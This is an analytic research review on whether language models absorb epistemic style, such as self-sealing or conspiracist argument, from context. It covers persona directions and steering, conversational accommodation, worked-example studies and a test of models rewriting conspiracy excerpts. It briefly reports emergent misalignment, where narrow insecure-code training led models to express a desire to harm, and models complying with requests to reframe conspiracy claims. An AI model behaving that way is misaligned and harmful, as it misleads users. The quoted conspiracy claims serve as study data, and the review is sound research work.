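The probability of a one-sided writer has risen from 0.10 to 0.56, although no single sentence was strong evidence. Suppose also that one-sided writers explain away the next piece of counterevidence 80% of the time and balanced writers 10% of the time. Before reading the article, the model should expect the writer to explain it away with probability 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17. After six sentences, the same calculation gives 0.49. The calculation does not depend on whether the counterevidence concerns the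 article's topic, so the hidden-writer model predicts some carry-over to other topics.

How much a sentence reveals about its writer depends on why they wrote it. Balanced and one-sided writers will both write a one-sided speech if asked, so a requested speech should reveal little about which kind of writer produced it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a similar effect in training in *The Persona Selection Model*. Models trained to write insecure code when nobody asked for it may go on to express a desire to harm people, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. If context works the same way, a requested style should carry over into a model's writing less than an unrequested one.

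Xie and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions, this kind of inference can arise from prediction alone. They assumed that the model fits its training data perfectly, that a simple random process generates each document, and that the training data already contained the idea behind the examples. They also trained small networks on artificial text and found that learning from examples depended on the text having this kind of hidden structure. Real documents are much messier, so the formula is best treated as a description of what a good predictor would do.

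### Why training on claims might leave manner alone

Developers train chatbots to avoid false claims. One hypothesis is that this may not change how the chatbots argue, because training that checks only conclusions would reward a true conclusion even if the argument for it was self-sealing.

In the hidden-writer model, such training lowers the weight of every writer with a false position, whatever their manner. Suppose it multiplies those weights by 0.02. If one-sided writers have 56% of the weight on each side of the question before training, they still have 56% of the total weight afterwards, so the training changes the model's claims but not its manner.

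The result is different if manner and position go together. Suppose that, after the article, the weights are as follows:

| | False position | True position |
|---|---|---|
| **One-sided** | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| **Balanced** | 0.20 | 0.24 |

One-sided writers again have 56% of the weight. Multiplying the false column by 0.02 leaves weights of 0.01 and 0.06 for the one-sided writers and 0.004 and 0.24 for the balanced ones. The one-sided share therefore falls to 0.07 / 0.314, or 22%. This case is probably closer to real text, where conspiracy theories and self-sealing arguments often appear together. The hypothesis therefore holds only if the model has learned to treat manner and position as at least partly separate. Developers may also reward a balanced tone directly, which would change the manner regardless of what happened to the claims.

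Marks and colleagues think of training after pre-training as refining a single character, the Assistant, whose replies the model then predicts. They say they don't know how complete this account is. In the worked example, it means a chatbot starts with much longer odds against a one-sided writer. At odds of 1 to 999, six sentences would raise the probability of a one-sided writer to only about 1%, and it would take eighteen sentences to raise it above 50%.

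The simple calculation also overstates the influence of an article that a user pastes in, because the article's writer isn't the one replying. The article is direct evidence about its own writer and at most indirect evidence about the writer of the reply. It could still have some influence, since people who talk to each other tend to resemble each other in the training data.

### Do models infer writers?

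In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network wrote A-type statements 89% of the time.

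These authors differ only in what they believe, so the experiment shows that a network can infer a writer's beliefs. Andreas also discusses a test of larger models on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The prompts dealt only with unrelated questions, so the models couldn't have copied the wrong answers from them. If the models inferred an unreliable writer, that would explain the drop well. However, the conspiracy prompt combined false claims with whatever style they were written in, and the test scored only truth, so it can't show whether the models also argued like conspiracy theorists.

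*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) comes closer to separating style from content. A model played a range of characters, each of which summarised the same thirty news articles in one sentence each. The model then played each character again and judged whether it had written a given summary. Every character recognised its own summaries best, answering "me" with an average probability of 0.78. Since the articles were the same for every character, much of the clue must be in how the characters wrote, though they may also have picked out different facts.

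Recognising a writer is easier than imitating one. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that leading models still struggle to reproduce the style of everyday authors from a few samples. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), a model tried to write posts in the style of fifty bloggers, given anything from five sample posts to an explicit style profile. On an automatic measure of authorship, the text from every method resembled the target blogger's writing less than another blogger's writing did.

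*Personality Latents* (2026) did carry people's personality from their writing into a model's output, but instead of just having the model read the writing, it had to represent each person by a set of numbers and adjust them until the model predicted that person's writing well. Even then, personality traits weren't the main difference between people's numbers. These failures to imitate individuals don't rule out style transfer, because many writers can share the same epistemic style. But they make it unwise to assume that a model picks up everything a text reveals about its writer.

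### Persona directions

Researchers can also look for the inferred writer inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the direction that corresponds to a trait, researchers have the model write with the trait and without it, and subtract the averages:

persona direction = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

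Researchers can then add a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it writes, which is called steering, and see whether the trait becomes stronger.

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) did this for ways of reasoning. One direction came from comparing responses written "like a strategic planner" with responses written under an instruction not to plan. Another represented an arbiter. In one of the paper's examples, steering toward it partway through a chain of thought made the model commit to a solution and stop reasoning. Deciding when to stop considering alternatives is part of an epistemic style, so this is some evidence that a direction can control more than tone.

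The hidden-writer model implies that such directions should already form during pre-training, when a model learns to predict many different writers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steered a model with persona directions at five stages of its pre-training and found effects three to ten times as large as those of random directions of the same size. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that a persona direction works like a gate to a broad set of inferences that the model has already learned. If so, shifting a model slightly toward a suspicious character could change how it reasons about bakeries as well as vaccines. The main support for this proposal is research on models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training, so it is less clear whether text in the context can open the same gate.

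In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the directions for 275 characters in three models. The characters differed most along a range from assistant-like ones, such as a consultant or reviewer, to theatrical ones, such as a bard or ghost. The models' default voice was near the assistant-like end. In the one model whose base version the researchers could compare, the main differences between characters were nearly identical before and after instruction tuning.

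They then followed the models through simulated conversations. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near their default, while emotional conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. The latest user message alone predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. The model's earlier position mattered less. If manner behaves the same way, an article may affect the next reply but have much less influence once the user asks a practical question about a bakery.

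Manner may not behave the same way, because Lu and colleagues measured how assistant-like a model was rather than its manner. The two may be related, since in one of the models the traits closest to the default included "calm", "methodical" and "moderate", and "zealous" was among the furthest. But a model that moves away from its default by becoming more poetic can still weigh evidence fairly.

### How evidence in the context adds up

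Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how quickly a context shifts a model toward a character. Llama-3.1-8B read up to 128 questions with answers that fitted a character, such as a psychopath who would do whatever it takes to get what they want. It then answered a new question. Their equation for the odds that the model answers in character has the same form as the worked example, but uses logarithms, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying:

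log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a × m

Here b is the log odds before any examples, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of steering. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Steering thus acts like a change in the prior odds, and examples act like evidence. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average answers on data not used to fit it.

Because the exponent 1 − α is less than 1, each new example multiplies the odds by a smaller factor than the one before, so the constant factor of 1.5 in the worked example is a simplification. Suppose α is 0.5 and the first sentence still multiplies the odds by 1.5. Six sentences then raise the probability of a one-sided writer from 0.10 to only 0.23, and thirty are needed to raise it above 0.5. The equation also predicts that a model will change slowly at first and then suddenly as the odds approach even,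 which is what Bigelow and colleagues observed. An experiment with short articles might therefore find no effect, even if a longer text would have a large one.

But this experiment measured yes-or-no answers about what the character thinks and would do, so it concerns position more than manner. The examples were also formatted as the model's own earlier answers. That makes them far better evidence about who is answering than an article by a stranger would be. (Worked examples that demonstrate a form of reasoning raise separate questions.)

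*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the model's own role matters. The researchers found a direction in a model's activations that separated true answers from false ones, then replayed scripted conversations as though the model had taken part in them. In one script, the model's character endorses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterwards, the direction classified false answers about chakras as true. The model's accuracy on such questions fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

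In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the classification flipped depending on whose turn it was. The change was much weaker after openly fictional stories. Lampinen and colleagues take this to suggest that the model's representations follow the role it is playing, rather than reflecting a lasting change in what it believes.

As with the stories, the model can read a pasted article without taking on the writer's role, so style transfer from an article should be weaker than from earlier turns in which the model itself argued suspiciously. The science questions also suggest that carry-over to other topics may be limited, because most of the change stayed with the topic of the conversation. But those were changes in claims, and a habit of explaining away evidence isn't tied to chakras the way a belief in them is.

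### How closely models match a conversation's wording

The evidence on wording is much more direct. *Do language models accommodate their users?* tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The conversations came from collections of film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues written for learners of English. A model read at least the first five turns of a conversation and then took over one speaker's part.

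For length and for function words, such as articles and pronouns, the study compared each reply with the turn just before it:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here, a is the value for the reply and b is the value for the previous turn. A 12-word reply to an 8-word turn scores 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, and two turns of equal length score 1. For other words, the study measured how much of the reply's vocabulary was new and how many proper nouns it shared with the previous turn.

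Any two turns of ordinary English will have something in common, so the study compared each score with two baselines. The random baseline was a turn from elsewhere in the same collection, and the human baseline was the original speaker's actual reply. Sixteen models and three collections gave 48 comparisons for each feature. The table shows the share in which the models converged significantly more than each baseline.

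| Feature | More than random | More than human |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 81% | 62.5% |
| **Reuse of words** | 85% | 79.2% |
| **Proper nouns** | 100% | 35.4% |

Models exceeded the human baseline in 10% to 56% of cases, depending on the class of function word. The figure for length is doubtful because each of the sixteen models has the same published length score for the film scripts as for the radio interviews, to five decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The human score was much lower for the radio interviews, so the repeated numbers put every model above it.

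The function-word scores have a different problem, which is that they count a reply without quantifiers ("some", "many") as matching a previous turn without any, even if the model rarely uses quantifiers. The largest base version of Llama used them less than people did, by a similar margin whether or not the previous turn contained one. Some of its apparent convergence therefore came from its generally low use of quantifiers.

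Instruction-tuned models generally converged less than base models. In the everyday dialogues, about 24% of the vocabulary in human replies came from the previous turn, compared with 31% for the largest base version of Gemma and 24% for its instruction-tuned version. However, instruction-tuned models repeated proper nouns far more than people did. The weaker convergence fits the idea that instruction tuning gives a model a strong prior for one character. The paper suggests a simpler reason, that this training encourages models to add new information.

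The paper attributes convergence to pre-training on complete documents, often by a single author. The hidden-writer model explains it in much the same way. But a model could also match wording by repeating recent words, without inferring anything about a writer. The overlap in proper nouns looks like a case of this, since it rose sharply for the turn immediately before the reply. The two explanations lead to different predictions about features that the context doesn't contain. After an article about vaccines, a model that has inferred a suspicious writer might start explaining away evidence about a bakery, which a model that only repeats words won't do.

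One result does support the idea that models infer a kind of writer. On most measures, a model's first reply resembled the earlier turns of the speaker it was replacing more than the other speaker's. Models evidently keep track of who is talking, which again suggests that a stranger's article influences a model less than its own earlier words do.

### Real conversations with ChatGPT

In those experiments, the models were completing other people's conversations. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* instead used records of real users talking to ChatGPT, with up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. To find out who was adapting to whom, it needed a measure that treats the two sides separately:

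convergence of B toward A = P(B's reply has the feature | A's message has it) − P(B's reply has the feature)

If a model uses a negation in 50% of all its replies and in 71% of its replies to messages that contain one, its score is the difference, 0.21. A model that rarely uses quantifiers, whatever the user writes, scores close to zero, so this measure avoids the problem with the earlier measure.

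These are the scores for English:

| | ChatGPT toward users | Users toward ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| **Function words** | .068 | .035 |
| **Nouns** | .442 | .141 |
| **Negation** | .213 | .081 |

ChatGPT adapted its function words to its users about twice as much as they adapted theirs to it, and its nouns three times as much. It adapted more than its users did in all eight languages. In two collections of conversations between people, the adaptation scores were between .020 and .036 for function words and between .103 and .132 for nouns, so users adapted to ChatGPT roughly as much as they would have to a person. Adaptation showed no consistent trend over the course of a conversation, which fits a model that responds mostly to the latest message better than one that steadily narrows down what kind of writer the user is.

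The noun scores probably exaggerate the adaptation. The study selected mostly nouns that have synonyms, but a helpful reply still has to stay on the subject, so a question about a contract will get an answer about a contract. The conversations also involved only GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and current models may converge more or less than they did. The study didn't try to separate the effects of pre-training from those of later training.

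Two sentences can use nearly the same function words but handle evidence differently, as in "The trial was too small to settle the question" and "The trial was a fraud to hide the truth."

Negation is the closest link between the two. It showed the largest convergence of any class of function words, and people use words like "no", "not" and "never" to deny claims and rule out explanations. In the conversations between people, convergence on negation was close to zero. The earlier study's results were mixed. Models matched the previous turn's use of negation more than people did in the radio interviews, but mostly not in the other two collections.

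A model may also answer a negation with a negation for ordinary reasons. If a user writes that a program does not work, the model will probably explain why it does not work. Longer messages are also more likely to contain a negation, and if they get longer replies, those replies are more likely to contain one too. The word "not" can also serve opposite styles. "That study does not count" dismisses evidence, while "I do not know whether that study counts" leaves the question open. To connect negation with epistemic style, a study would have to record what each reply negates and check whether models dismiss evidence when their context contains such dismissals.

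## Copying the form of reasoning from worked examples

A worked example gives a problem, the steps of a solution and the answer. An experimenter can write nonsense steps that end in the right answer, or sensible steps that end in a wrong one. This separates the form of the reasoning from its conclusion more cleanly than comparing two articles about a vaccine does. The drawback is that nearly all the experiments use mathematics or logic.

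### Invalid steps with right answers

By 2022, researchers often put a few worked examples before a question, since this made models much better at problems with several steps. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, asked whether the steps had to make sense. In one of their examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get the 39 left. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, then that 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39. Its final answer is correct, although the 6 isn't in the problem and none of the steps help solve it.

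They rewrote all the examples like this by hand and tested InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, on 800 school-level word problems. They also tried examples with valid arithmetic but other faults:

| Steps in the examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **None, only the answer** | 15.4% |
| **Valid** | 48.5% |
| **Invalid** | 39.5% |
| **Sentences in jumbled order** | 25.8% |
| **About other people and other numbers** | 11.0% |

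Worked examples with invalid steps produced 73% of the improvement, calculated as (39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4). The paper's figure of 80% to 90% is higher because it compares total scores rather than improvements.

The model did not copy the invalid reasoning in the examples. After invalid examples, nearly every reply with a correct answer reached it by valid steps, and the replies that went wrong contained the same kinds of mistakes as replies to valid examples. The model did copy other faults. After irrelevant examples, 15 of the 20 replies that the researchers checked were also irrelevant, and many drifted to stock subjects such as cats and dogs. After jumbled examples, 14 of 20 were jumbled.

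Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to do such sums in pre-training, and that the examples mainly showed it what a solution should look like. They add that if the task was to write invalid steps, the model failed it. However, they did not base the invalid steps on any particular fallacy, so the examples contained no consistent error for the model to copy. They left a more systematic study of informal fallacies to future work.

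Later tests found similar results. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found that, on a varied set of difficult tasks, examples with illogical steps worked almost as well as valid ones and better than examples with answers alone. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid arithmetic examples with ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose accuracy barely changed. Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on worked steps for both tasks in the 2022 study, was not significantly affected even by irrelevant or jumbled examples. Examples may therefore matter least when a model has already learned its own way of working through a task.

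### Borrowing from similar problems

Models that write a long chain of thought can be more vulnerable to examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models good solutions to problems that closely resembled the one they had to solve. On math competition problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%.

In one case, the worked example used the digits 1 to 8 to make two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. Its solution split the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18. The new problem also used the digits 1 to 8, but was about numbers divisible by 22. The model copied the split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

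The paper presents the model's claim that both sums are 18 as a mistake, but the claim is correct if the number uses each digit from 1 to 8 exactly once. A number is divisible by 11 when its two sums of alternate digits differ by a multiple of 11. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the sums must be even. It can't exceed 16, because the four largest digits add up to 26 and the four smallest to 10. The only even multiple of 11 in that range is 0, so both sums must be 18. The model's real faults, which checking the 18 alone would not reveal, were that it took the 18 from the example instead of deriving it and that it ignored the requirement for a multiple of 22 to end in an even digit.

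In another case, the example turned a seating rule into a list of forbidden pairs, such as A–B and B–C. The new problem had sixteen chairs and forbade choosing three in a row, but allowed two. Listing the forbidden combinations would have helped, but the model skipped that step and forbade all adjacent pairs, as the example had. In effect, it applied the example's rule without its method, which is closer to copying content than to copying a way of reasoning.

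We can't tell from these cases how much of the lost accuracy came from copying. The example solutions for the competition problems averaged about 6,100 tokens (words or word fragments), so their length may have caused some of the loss. The paper's remedy was to have the model extract useful advice from the example and then solve the problem without seeing the example's solution. One model scored 54% this way, compared with 50% without examples. But the same model scored 56.7% when it criticised and revised its own answer without an example, so the extra work may have helped more than the advice.

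In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite, that reasoning models generally improved as they were given more worked examples, up to 128. The choice of examples may explain part of the difference. *From Harm to Help* used the available problems most similar to the one being solved. Chung and colleagues found that the most similar problems made worse examples than the least similar, because problems that look alike can need different methods.

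Chung and colleagues also compared sources of examples. They had some models solve the example problems themselves, then sorted the solutions by whether the answer was right. Both sets worked better as examples than the solutions supplied with the problems or solutions by a stronger model. They take this to mean that examples help when they are easy for the model to follow. But a wrong answer can come from one slip in an otherwise sensible solution, so the comparison is better evidence about wrong answers than about bad reasoning.

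Another of their tests changed the reasoning itself. They kept every geometry question and answer but replaced all the solutions with the solution to the first question:

| | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B, matching solutions** | 57.62% | 67.01% |
| **Qwen3-8B, repeated solution** | 57.62% | 65.76% |
| **Qwen3-14B, matching solutions** | 66.17% | 73.07% |
| **Qwen3-14B, repeated solution** | 67.01% | 70.56% |

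The lower scores at 128 examples are weaker evidence that models absorb procedures from the examples than Chung and colleagues believe. They see the scores as direct evidence, but even with the same irrelevant solution repeated 128 times, the smaller model kept 87% of its improvement and the larger one 51%. The larger model's loss of 2.5 points is also no bigger than the difference between its scores on two orderings of the same 128 geometry examples, which were 74.32% and 71.80%.

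Correct examples can also teach a model unintended habits. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models label sentences as positive or negative after reading 32 labelled examples. They edited some of the examples, for instance changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. Every example was still correct, but accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below the score with no examples. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model infers more than the task from its examples, such as which features matter and how to handle distractions. If the label depends on a negation in many examples, the model may start reversing its judgement where it shouldn't. This explanation resembles the hidden-writer model, but with an inferred rule instead of an inferred writer. The study is a better precedent for style transfer than the invalid sums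 because its examples shared a pattern.

### Telling a model how to reason

An experimenter can also directly instruct a model to use a particular form of reasoning. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, induction infers a rule from cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) collected questions that each suited one of these types, such as number sequences for induction. They told models which type to use, whether or not it suited the question, and had another model label the type each reply used. In a check, those labels agreed well with human labels.

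On average, 43.5% of replies used the type of reasoning that suited the question even though the instruction named a different one. Only 18.6% followed an unsuitable instruction, and 5.7% used a type that was neither suitable nor requested. In the remaining 32.2%, the instruction suited the question and the model followed it.

The models overrode unsuitable instructions more often than these percentages suggest, because the percentages also count instructions that suited the question. If all three instructions were equally common, two thirds of them conflicted with the question, so the models overrode 65% of the conflicting instructions (43.5 / 66.7) and obeyed 28% (18.6 / 66.7).

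Llama3.1-8B used the requested type of reasoning most often, in 65.1% of its replies, and Olmo3-7B least often, in 39%. A model that ignored the instructions would match them a third of the time by chance, so Olmo3-7B's rate was only slightly above chance. GPT-5.1 used the suitable type in 88.1% of its replies. Qwen models used the suitable type more often, and followed the instructions less often, when they wrote out a chain of thought in their built-in thinking mode. On logic puzzles, replies that used the suitable type were right 20 to 40 percentage points more often than replies that followed an unsuitable instruction.

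Some responses used the language of the requested type of reasoning without reasoning that way. In one example, the premises stated that Montana includes the city of Missoula, and the question was whether it followed that Montana is home to Missoula. Llama3.3-70B, instructed to reason abductively, wrote that it would look for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", but then cited the premise and deduced the answer. Counting abductive terms would have wrongly suggested that the model's reasoning had changed.

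Tan and colleagues could still identify the instructed type of reasoning from the models' activations, and steering Olmo toward compliance made it follow instructions up to 29% more often. Models evidently can reason in a way that doesn't suit the question, but they usually don't when the question has an obvious method.

This experiment used instructions to request a style and included no worked examples. It suggests that a form of reasoning is harder to change than wording, at least where the wrong form leads to wrong answers.

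### Training on wrong solutions

Two training studies show what a model can learn by training on worked solutions, which may be much more than it picks up by reading them in its context.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, by rewarding success, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, but Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either.

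They then trained Llama on solutions that displayed these habits and two others, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target, before starting the rewarded training. Llama now did about as well as Qwen. It did equally well when all the solutions were wrong but still displayed the habits. When the reasoning was left out or replaced by filler, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%.

This separates the form of reasoning from its correctness, but training on wrong solutions was only the first stage. After that, rewards for right answers determined which habits the model kept. Checking and backtracking became more common, while the other two habits faded when the model had learned all four together. Gandhi and colleagues therefore showed that a model can learn useful habits from wrong solutions and then benefit from them. When a model picks up habits from its context, there are no rewards to strengthen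 the good ones or remove the bad ones.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems. They damaged the solutions in various ways and measured the average score on four sets of problems:

| Solutions used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| **None (before training)** | 54.2 |
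| **Correct** | 66.3 |
| **Wrong answers** | 63.1 |
| **No sentences with words like "wait"** | 63.0 |
| **70% of digits random** | 62.0 |
| **All digits random** | 2.7 |
| **Steps in random order** | 56.1 |

The paper gives the score before training as 56.7, but the four component scores average 54.2. The model trained on shuffled steps (last row) therefore scored slightly higher than the untrained model, not slightly lower as the paper's figure implies.

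Solutions with wrong answers kept almost three quarters of the improvement, about the same share as invalid examples did in the 2022 experiment. The paper's subtitle overstates the result by claiming that structure matters and content doesn't, since the model trained on entirely random digits could hardly solve anything. A fairer summary is that the model could learn from solutions with many errors as long as the steps followed from each other.

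The shuffled solutions also show that a model can learn to use words that signal reconsideration without learning what they are for. After that training, more than 92% of replies began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Li and colleagues found that these models used even more such words than the one trained on intact solutions, but were far less accurate.

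### From arithmetic to argument

Models can learn to check their work from solutions with wrong answers, but none of these experiments tested whether arguments with right conclusions can also teach them to ignore counterevidence. The result may not carry over, because checking helps a model reach the right answer, so training that rewards right answers will tend to preserve it. Explaining away counterevidence usually makes an answer worse, and at best does no harm when the conclusion happens to be right.

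The failure to copy invalid arithmetic isn't very reassuring either. Training data probably contains very few sums in which a stray 6 leads to the right answer, but many arguments that dismiss inconvenient evidence. Given worked examples of such arguments, a model would be choosing between two familiar ways of arguing rather than adopting one it has barely seen. It can also fall back on a standard method for arithmetic, but there is no standard method for deciding how far to trust a trial that the manufacturer paid for.

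However, developers train chatbots to give balanced answers. If this habit is strong, it might protect a model from the influence of one-sided examples, much as practice with arithmetic seems to have protected Flan-PaLM.

The closest evidence on argument again comes from training. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) examined models trained on demonstrations of resisting pressure, such as a claim that most people favour a certain answer. In its case studies, these models wrote sentences like "I should not let popular opinion influence my judgment" and then gave a wrong answer without analysing the problem, which the paper calls "performative independence". This behaviour suggests that a model might pick up a careful writer's phrases from examples without becoming more careful.

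A self-sealing style of reasoning may be easier to copy than a careful one, because copying the wording could be enough. A model that copies only the wording of a check hasn't checked anything, but one that copies the wording of a dismissal, such as "they would say that, since they paid for it", has still dismissed the evidence.

A direct test would use worked arguments instead of worked sums. Each example could ask whether a bus lane shortened journeys, list the findings and reach the conclusion they support. One version would explain away the contrary findings by attacking whoever produced them, and the other would weigh them. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), a model edited training answers to include a chosen bad pattern of reasoning, with as few changes as possible so that the results stayed correct. The same method would work for writing these pairs of in-context examples.

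The model would then answer a question about a bakery, given mixed evidence and no instructions about style. A further set of examples, each with a different fault, would test whether the model needs a consistent habit to copy. The experiment should also vary the number of examples widely, because in the geometry test, matching solutions to their questions made no clear difference with 16 examples and only a modest difference with 128.

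## Keeping a text's framing while rejecting its claims

People often ask a model to rewrite, summarise or fact-check a text. The model could correct the text's false claims and still keep its framing, meaning which facts it includes, how it arranges them and how its wording colours them. Framing is broader than epistemic style. A sarcastic tone is framing but affects only wording, whereas leaving out a trial that found no effect is also selective use of evidence.

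### Six traits of conspiracist writing

*CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing this. The researchers collected 1,974 excerpts from online conspiracy articles and labelled them with traits from CONSPIR, a checklist that cognitive scientists wrote to help teachers and fact-checkers recognise conspiracist reasoning on any topic. The researchers merged two of the checklist's seven traits, both kinds of distrust, because they could rarely tell them apart.

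| Trait | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Contradictory** | Holding beliefs that can't both be true | Princess Diana was murdered, and she also faked her death |
| **Overriding suspicion** | Extreme distrust of every official account | Putting the climate "crisis" in scare quotes and mocking it |
| **Nefarious intent** | Assuming that the conspirators have evil motives | A secret network wants the weak to die |
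| **Persecuted victim** | Seeing one's own side as both victim and hero | Ordinary people are waking up to the rich con artists who prey on them |
| **Immune to evidence** | Treating counterevidence as part of the plot | The more vaccine studies there are, the deeper the plot must go |
| **Re-interpreting randomness** | Connecting chance events to the plot | Two vaccinated cricketers collapsed, which can't be a coincidence |

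"Immune to evidence" (another name for self-sealing argument) and overriding suspicion are closer to epistemic style than nefarious intent is, because both concern how a writer treats evidence. Nefarious intent is largely a claim about other people's motives, so a model that keeps it has kept a claim as well as a style.

Two annotators spent eight hours a week for eighteen weeks marking passages in 59 articles. They could mark passages of any length, so the researchers measured agreement with gamma, which counts overlapping passages as partial agreement and ranges from 1 for perfect agreement to 0 or below for agreement no better than chance. Overall gamma was 0.57, close to the 0.54 in a similar study of fallacies. It was 0.55 for overriding suspicion, 0.39 for immunity to evidence, and slightly below zero for contradictory beliefs, which made up only 1.6% of the labels. One of the researchers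 then settled the disagreements. If trained readers agree only moderately on which passages explain evidence away, it will be hard to measure whether a rewritten passage still does so.

### The rewriting test

For the rewriting test, Bates and colleagues chose 50 false claims about topics such as vaccines and Covid-19 from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that fact-checkers have investigated. They paired each claim with a conspiracist excerpt on a similar topic, taking the most sensational of the five excerpts with the most similar wording. They then asked six models to rewrite each text to sound more journalistic.

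The researchers sorted the 600 replies into three groups. A model deflected if it rejected the request altogether. For example, one model answered a claim that vaccines had killed 50 million people in 1918 by explaining that there was no credible evidence for it. A model equivocated if it treated the text as false or problematic but still worked with it, and complied if it wrote what the user wanted without resistance. On average, the models complied with 40.3% of the conspiracist excerpts and 19.7% of the fact-checked claims. These are the compliance rates for four of them:

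| | Conspiracist excerpts | Fact-checked claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 28% | 8% |
| **Gemini** | 42% | 20% |
| **GPT-4o** | 54% | 30% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 56% | 22% |

The other two models differed more in how they resisted. DeepSeek-R1 deflected 48% of the fact-checked claims but only 2% of the excerpts. QwenLong-L1-32B equivocated on 30% of the claims and 50% of the excerpts. Claude deflected the two kinds of text at nearly the same rate (48% and 44%), so its higher compliance with the excerpts came mostly from equivocating less. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and current ones may behave differently.

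Bates and colleagues conclude that models reproduce conspiracist framing even when they would deflect a comparable falsehood that fact-checkers have refuted. This doesn't seem to be because the models fail to recognise the framing. Claude and GPT-4o scored about the same when asked to name the main trait in an excerpt (57 and 59 out of 100), but in the rewriting test Claude deflected 44% of the excerpts and GPT-4o deflected 6%.

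However, the three groups don't show whether a text's framing survives when its claim is rejected. A model that complies usually keeps both, and one that deflects keeps neither. Only equivocation could reject a claim but keep its framing, and the researchers did not score the rewritten texts for CONSPIR traits. They argue that equivocation often presents a conspiracy theory as one side of a legitimate debate. In one of their examples, a model turned a claim that 5G radiation is most dangerous to unborn babies and other children into three short articles about growing concern and an ongoing debate. The original was a single assertion that mentioned no debate, so the model added this framing.

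Compliance can also change how a text presents evidence. In one excerpt, the writer declares that powerful institutions accept the murder of children and that complicit authorities allow it. The rewritten version keeps the accusation but drops the writer's certainty, reporting "growing allegations" and saying that critics blame the authorities. Scoring each excerpt and its rewritten version for the same traits would show which parts of the framing are usually kept.

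In a further test that complicates the main finding, Bates and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite all the excerpts, and it deflected 10.3% of them. It was significantly more likely to deflect excerpts with nefarious intent or immunity to evidence, while the other four traits made no significant difference. Immunity to evidence is the clearest case of bad reasoning among the six traits, so GPT-4o was at least somewhat sensitive to how the excerpts argued.

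The researchers suggest that safety training works like a keyword filter, reacting to open signs of malice or dismissal. Self-sealing arguments may also have an effect because they have to mention the evidence they dismiss. For example, a writer who says that vaccine studies only prove how far the plot reaches has revealed that studies contradict the theory. The researchers tested one trait at a time, but the traits often occur together and some may be more common on certain topics, so something else about these excerpts could have triggered the deflections. The lack of an effect for contradictory beliefs means little because there were so few examples.

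### Other explanations for the result

The simplest explanation for why a model keeps a text's framing is that it is following instructions. A user who asks for an article to sound more journalistic usually wants the same argument in a different tone, and an editor who removed the argument would be doing the job badly. The framing that remains after such an edit is partly what the user requested, as it would be in a legal summary written for one party.

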